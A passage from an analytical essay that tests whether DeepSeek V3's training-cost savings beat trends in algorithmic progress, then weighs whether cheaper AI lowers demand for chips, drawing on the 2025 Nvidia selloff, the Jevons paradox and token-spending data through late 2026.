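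His arithmetic also depends on the dates of the models compared. At his rate, costs fall fourfold in a year, but elsewhere in the essay he compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, costs would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. With the allowance for quality, the normal saving is then 4.5x to 6.3x, rather than 8x. V3 would be behind the trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, on trend at $30 million, and ahead of it at $40 million.

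The allowance for quality is just as uncertain. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 42.0% of a set of real software problems, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8%. On a set of mathematics problems, V3 scored 90.2% and Sonnet 78.3%, so a buyer who wanted a model mostly for mathematics would see no reason for any allowance.

Amodei also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost users about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier. That is a fall of 6.3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year, but attributed only about 3x a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Prices therefore fall faster than the compute a model needs, so they are a poor guide to what V3 should have cost to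 train.

### The choice of comparator

V3 looks much more impressive next to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. V3 used a tenth as much compute per token, and because both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, its whole training run also used about a tenth as much. The two base models were almost equally good at predicting a standard collection of text, and V3 did clearly better on mathematics and code. A tenfold saving in five months corresponds to about 250x a year, far above any proposed trend.

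The tenfold figure is correct, but much of it reflects Llama's inefficiency. Llama was a dense model and not the most efficient of its day. Qwen 72B, a tougher comparison, needed only 1.6 times as much compute per token as V3, though V3 beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests.

### The choice of trend

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic progress is. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. A later update put the 95% confidence interval at 1.5x to 64x a year. Their method assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false".

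*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, gives a much higher estimate. For each of several capability levels, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the compute required fell. His median was 16x a year and his weighted average about 60x. This kind of estimate is more relevant to V3, because DeepSeek was catching up with abilities that other models already had. It is also very noisy, because some of the trend lines are based on only a handful of models, including one that implies a fall of 30,000x a year.

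In February 2026, Ho reviewed this evidence and gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2x and 50x. The table shows the saving that each rate implies for V3. The Claude column assumes a gap of 7 to 10 months and keeps Amodei's factor of two for quality.

| Assumed yearly fall | Source | Expected saving against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Expected saving against Llama 3.1 405B |
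|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.8x to 5.0x | 1.6x |
| 4x | Amodei | 4.5x to 6.3x | 1.8x |
| 10x | Ho, Epoch AI | 7.7x to 14x | 2.6x |
| 16x | Scher's median, MIRI | 10x to 20x | 3.2x |
| 60x | Scher's average, MIRI | 22x to 61x | 5.5x |
| | **V3's actual saving** | **3.6x to 7.2x** | **about 10x** |

V3 was ahead of every trend in the table when compared with Llama. Compared with Claude, it may have been ahead of the 3x trend but was behind the 10x one. Under Ho's full range of 2x to 50x, any saving over Claude between 3x and 52x would count as on trend, so V3 could hardly have failed that test. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since Amodei estimated costs in dollars while the others counted operations.

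### Where the gains come from

Ho found the fast estimates puzzling. If efficiency improved 10x a year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet the two models are not that different in design. He suggested that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and that some innovations save more as training runs get larger.

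For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300,000 of V3's compute, and they thought data quality might matter less for large models. Still, the result suggests that some of V3's advantage over Llama may come from its data. DeepSeek says it increased the share of mathematics and code and removed more duplicate text, but no one can measure the effect without the data.

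In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues examined the effect of scale by comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data.

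If they are right, the historical trend is a poor guide to how much compute V3 should have saved. Both of those changes were common knowledge by 2024, so they can't explain a difference between V3 and other recent Transformers. Only small improvements remained, such as mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a 2x efficiency gain at any scale. By that standard, even a severalfold saving over a good model less than a year older was unusual. But the evidence is thin, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and, as Ho noted, they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

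The same findings suggest that a lab with little compute could miss such savings, because an innovation that helps only in large runs may look useless in small ones. Peter Barnett was more optimistic about small labs in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He cataloged 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s.

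These results are compatible, because Barnett counted innovations without weighing how much each one saved. Confirming an idea may also take much more compute than inventing it. DeepSeek's large test of its bias method took about 7 × 10²² FLOP for each version of the model, or 2% of V3's pre-training. At V3's training speed, that would take a little over a day on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, or ten months on eight chips.

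## Whether cheaper training lowers the demand for chips

A company that learns to train a good model with a tenth of the compute can buy fewer chips, or it can keep buying them and train a better model. On January 27, 2025, investors sold chip stocks heavily because they expected companies to buy fewer chips.

### The selloff of January 27, 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17% that Monday, their worst day since March 2020. The $589 billion loss in market value was more than twice the one-day record for any company, the $279 billion that Nvidia lost the previous September. According to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Broadcom, another chip company, also lost 17%, and Oracle, which runs data centers, lost 14%.

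Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described "fears of peak spending on GPUs". The fears had some basis. Nvidia's customers had planned their purchases assuming that a leading model needs an enormous cluster. If a tenth of the chips were enough, they might already own more than they needed. DeepSeek had also given its models away, so a company that spent billions on a better one might face a free equivalent within months and never earn the money back. Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, which left them vulnerable to even a modest cut in expected growth.

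The timing of investors' reaction is harder to defend, because DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier. Investors reacted only after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

Cantor thought the fears about chip demand were badly mistaken and advised clients to buy Nvidia. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". He thought R1 was not bad for AI companies and, even more clearly, not bad for Nvidia. The difference makes sense because a cheap rival can take an AI company's customers but still needs chips to run its models.

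### Nadella and the Jevons paradox

On the day of the selloff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after the efficient Watt steam engine had spread and England's coal consumption had soared (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*).

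The economist Shane Greenstein explains the original argument in Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*. Many people in Britain feared that the country would run out of coal. Optimists replied that steam engines kept improving and would soon need much less coal. Jevons pointed out that a better engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for turning wheels. Coal consumption would therefore fall less than the optimists expected and might even rise.

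Greenstein stresses that cheaper training can either raise or lower demand for chips. He reads Nadella's post as a warning against assuming that demand must fall, which is a more modest claim than the one Nadella made.

Whether consumption rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose that a new method lets a chip produce k times as many tokens per hour, and that competition cuts the price of a token by the same factor. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, e: if it is constant, buyers will want kᵉ times as many tokens. Each token now takes 1/k as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of:

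kᵉ × 1/k = kᵉ⁻¹

For a fourfold gain in efficiency, this gives:

| Elasticity (e) | Tokens used | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | Half as much |
| 1 | 4 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | Twice as much |

Nadella is right if the elasticity is above 1, and the investors are right if it is below 1. The price per token has fallen as far as the compute per token, so total spending on tokens changes by the same factor as total compute. That is why people later tested the argument with spending data.

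The formula is about running models. V3 became famous for its cheap training, but its design also made it cheap to run. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* notes that DeepSeek was due to charge other firms less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of the elasticity, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Several providers often sell the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could measure how usage changed with price while the model's quality stayed fixed. A provider whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens.

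That is just above 1, but it overstates how much the whole market responds, because some of those extra tokens would otherwise have been bought from a competitor selling the same model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller and the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. Even if their highest estimate, 1.11, applied to the whole market, a fourfold gain in efficiency would raise compute use by only about 16%.

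In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI discounted two versions of its GPT-5.6 model, Terra and Luna, and their share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. According to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, about three quarters of that gain was share lost by other companies' models.

The estimate is less informative about longer periods. A firm may take a year to decide to use AI, and a week's change in price won't speed up that decision. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility that the paradox holds over several years, the period that matters to someone building a data center.

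### Amodei's argument about smarter models

Amodei also expected efficiency to raise spending on chips, but his argument is about training and would hold even if AI gained no new users. Nadella's depends on greater use of AI, whether or not models improve.

In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If an innovation halves the compute needed, a lab that still spends $10 million gets a model that solves about 46%. He argued that smarter models are so valuable that labs put the entire saving into training them, and usually spend more than before.

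The first half of this is easier to accept than the second. In the illustration, a tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points both before and after the innovation. The innovation therefore gives a lab a new reason to raise its budget only if each further point is worth more than the last, for example because a model that can finish a job unaided is far more valuable than one that can do most of it. Amodei believes this about AI, but an investor who sold Nvidia presumably didn't.

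Buyers of AI have behaved partly as he expected labs to. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they spent the savings on better models. However, at the end of the year, about nine tenths of tokens still came from models clearly weaker than the best available.

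Both men had money at stake. Greenstein points out that Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, which investors suddenly thought might be worth less. Amodei's company needed to raise large sums for chips. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but it may explain why neither man said much about what would make his argument fail.

### Why demand might level off

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but thought the appeal to Jevons misleading. Greater efficiency can lead to extra consumption, which economists call the rebound effect, but most studies of modern energy markets find it too weak to cancel the saving. Drivers with more efficient cars mostly spend less on fuel. In water markets, however, greater efficiency has often increased consumption. Because the effect varies between markets, what happened with coal in the nineteenth century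 can't show what will happen with chips.

Computers are a closer comparison, and their history supports both sides. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. For most of that time, people responded by spending more on computing, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000. The share then fell to about 0.6% by early 2025, when Barnett wrote, even though computers kept getting cheaper. This may be because most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one and would gain little from a second.

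The same could happen with chatbots. Once nearly everyone has a good one for routine tasks, a method that halves the compute per answer will mostly reduce total compute use. Barnett thought AI would probably avoid this because it might replace human workers, whose wages make up about 60% of American GDP. If spending on compute rose to that level, it would grow a hundredfold. He also argued that V3's main innovations should still help in much larger training runs, which gives labs a reason to attempt such runs.

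Barnett's historical evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly, and he took this to contradict the idea that better algorithms reduce spending. The rise does rule out a reduction large enough to outweigh everything else that was pushing spending up, but spending might have grown even faster without the better algorithms.

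### Spending after R1

The investors who feared in January 2025 that spending had peaked were wrong about the next two years. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* (资本记事, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance, puts the combined capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as servers and data centers) of the four big North American cloud companies at $208.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84.2% from a year earlier. The companies' plans for the whole of 2026 came to around $730 billion.

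Buyers also bid up the price of renting chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48% over the year to November 2026. In 2024, DeepSeek had assumed a rent of $2 an hour for an H800. Almost two years later, when Hopper was no longer the newest generation, an H200 rented for $6.53 an hour on the spot market, according to the Sina column. The H200 has more memory than the H800, and American and Chinese rents may differ, but a glut of chips would have lowered rents for older ones.

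None of this proves that efficiency caused the boom. Capex was already growing quickly before R1, and it had other causes afterwards, including better models, reasoning models that write long answers, and competition between companies afraid of falling behind. Suppose that such causes increased the demand for tokens tenfold while efficiency rose fourfold, and that the elasticity was only 0.5. Total compute would then rise fivefold:

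10 × 4⁰·⁵⁻¹ = 5

Nvidia could have a wonderful few years and still sell chips for only half the compute it would have sold without the gain in efficiency. To know whether Nadella was right, we would need to know how many chips companies would have bought if DeepSeek and others had not become more efficient, which capex figures can't show.

Estimates that ignore this problem are implausibly high. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, used data from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and tracks what its customers spend on AI. As the price per token fell 43%, these businesses' token use grew to 11.1 times its earlier level, from which he calculated an elasticity of 4.3. This attributes the whole increase to the lower price and none of it to better models. He drew a similar inference from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. The company's quarterly sales growth rose from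 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 made tasks cheaper in November 2025. But customers may have wanted the new model for its quality.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, spending on tokens stopped keeping pace with their use. According to the Sina column, businesses in Ramp's data increased their AI spending by 42% in July but by only 1.5% in August and September together. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's own figure for October, a rise of 1.65%, which still brought spending to a record level. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the price Ramp's customers paid per token had fallen 41% since March.

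A small number of customers can noticeably change these totals. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median for all companies is $16.32.

OpenRouter's figures show the same change. Between a week in early January and one in mid-November, paid tokens rose 44-fold, the average price fell 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Most of the spending growth came early. OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. Over the last four weeks, token use was 39% higher than in the four weeks before, but spending was flat.

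The price elasticity of demand for tokens was falling toward 1, the point at which lower prices leave spending unchanged. Kedrosky (2026) wrote in *Chart of the Day* that it was falling "ever closer to zero", but at an elasticity of zero, lower prices wouldn't have increased token use at all.

Flat spending is bad news for companies that borrowed to build data centers, because they need revenue, but it is weaker evidence about demand for chips. If prices fell because each token took less compute, flat spending means roughly flat use of compute, as in the middle row of the table. If AI companies were accepting smaller profits to win customers, each token took as much compute as before, and OpenRouter's customers used 39% more compute in those four weeks. A shift to smaller models would also lower the average price, and EconoTimes warns that the amount of hardware a token takes can vary greatly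 between models.

Smaller profits probably explain some of the fall. According to the Sina column, the rent of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48% from late August, while the price of a million Anthropic tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75. A company renting B200s at those prices would have needed almost three times as many tokens from each chip hour to keep the same margin. That would be a very large gain in three months, though cheaper models and discounts for reusing stored text could account for part of it.

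Anthropic's filing attributes about $600 million of lost revenue growth to price cuts, according to the Sina column and SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. That loss is modest next to the company's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither account explains whether the $600 million allows for the extra use that lower prices attracted, so the figure is of little use for estimating elasticity.

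The stall may also have been brief. According to the Sina column, token spending rose 12% from the previous period and token use rose 27.2% in the latest Ramp data, which run up to November 15.

Some chip rents then began to fall. The column, citing SemiAnalysis, says that SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them again at around $5 an hour, 23% below the spot price. But the new Blackwell price only matches what large customers already paid. Older chips also normally get cheaper when a new generation is coming, and Nvidia's was due in 2027. Nebius, another seller, raised one of its Blackwell prices by 20% in October, and EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*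 (2026) reports that rents rose in November.

Barnett's question about saturation therefore remains open, but there is now some evidence. If demand for AI is to avoid saturating as demand for personal computers did, AI has to work without a person directing it. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that agents working around the clock would spread token use more evenly over the week. Among Ramp's customers, token use still drops sharply at weekends, just as ordinary card spending does, and weekend use isn't growing relative to the rest of the week. However, Ramp's data leave out many of the largest contracts, because big companies often buy directly from AI developers or through cloud providers, and those companies may be the most likely to run agents overnight.
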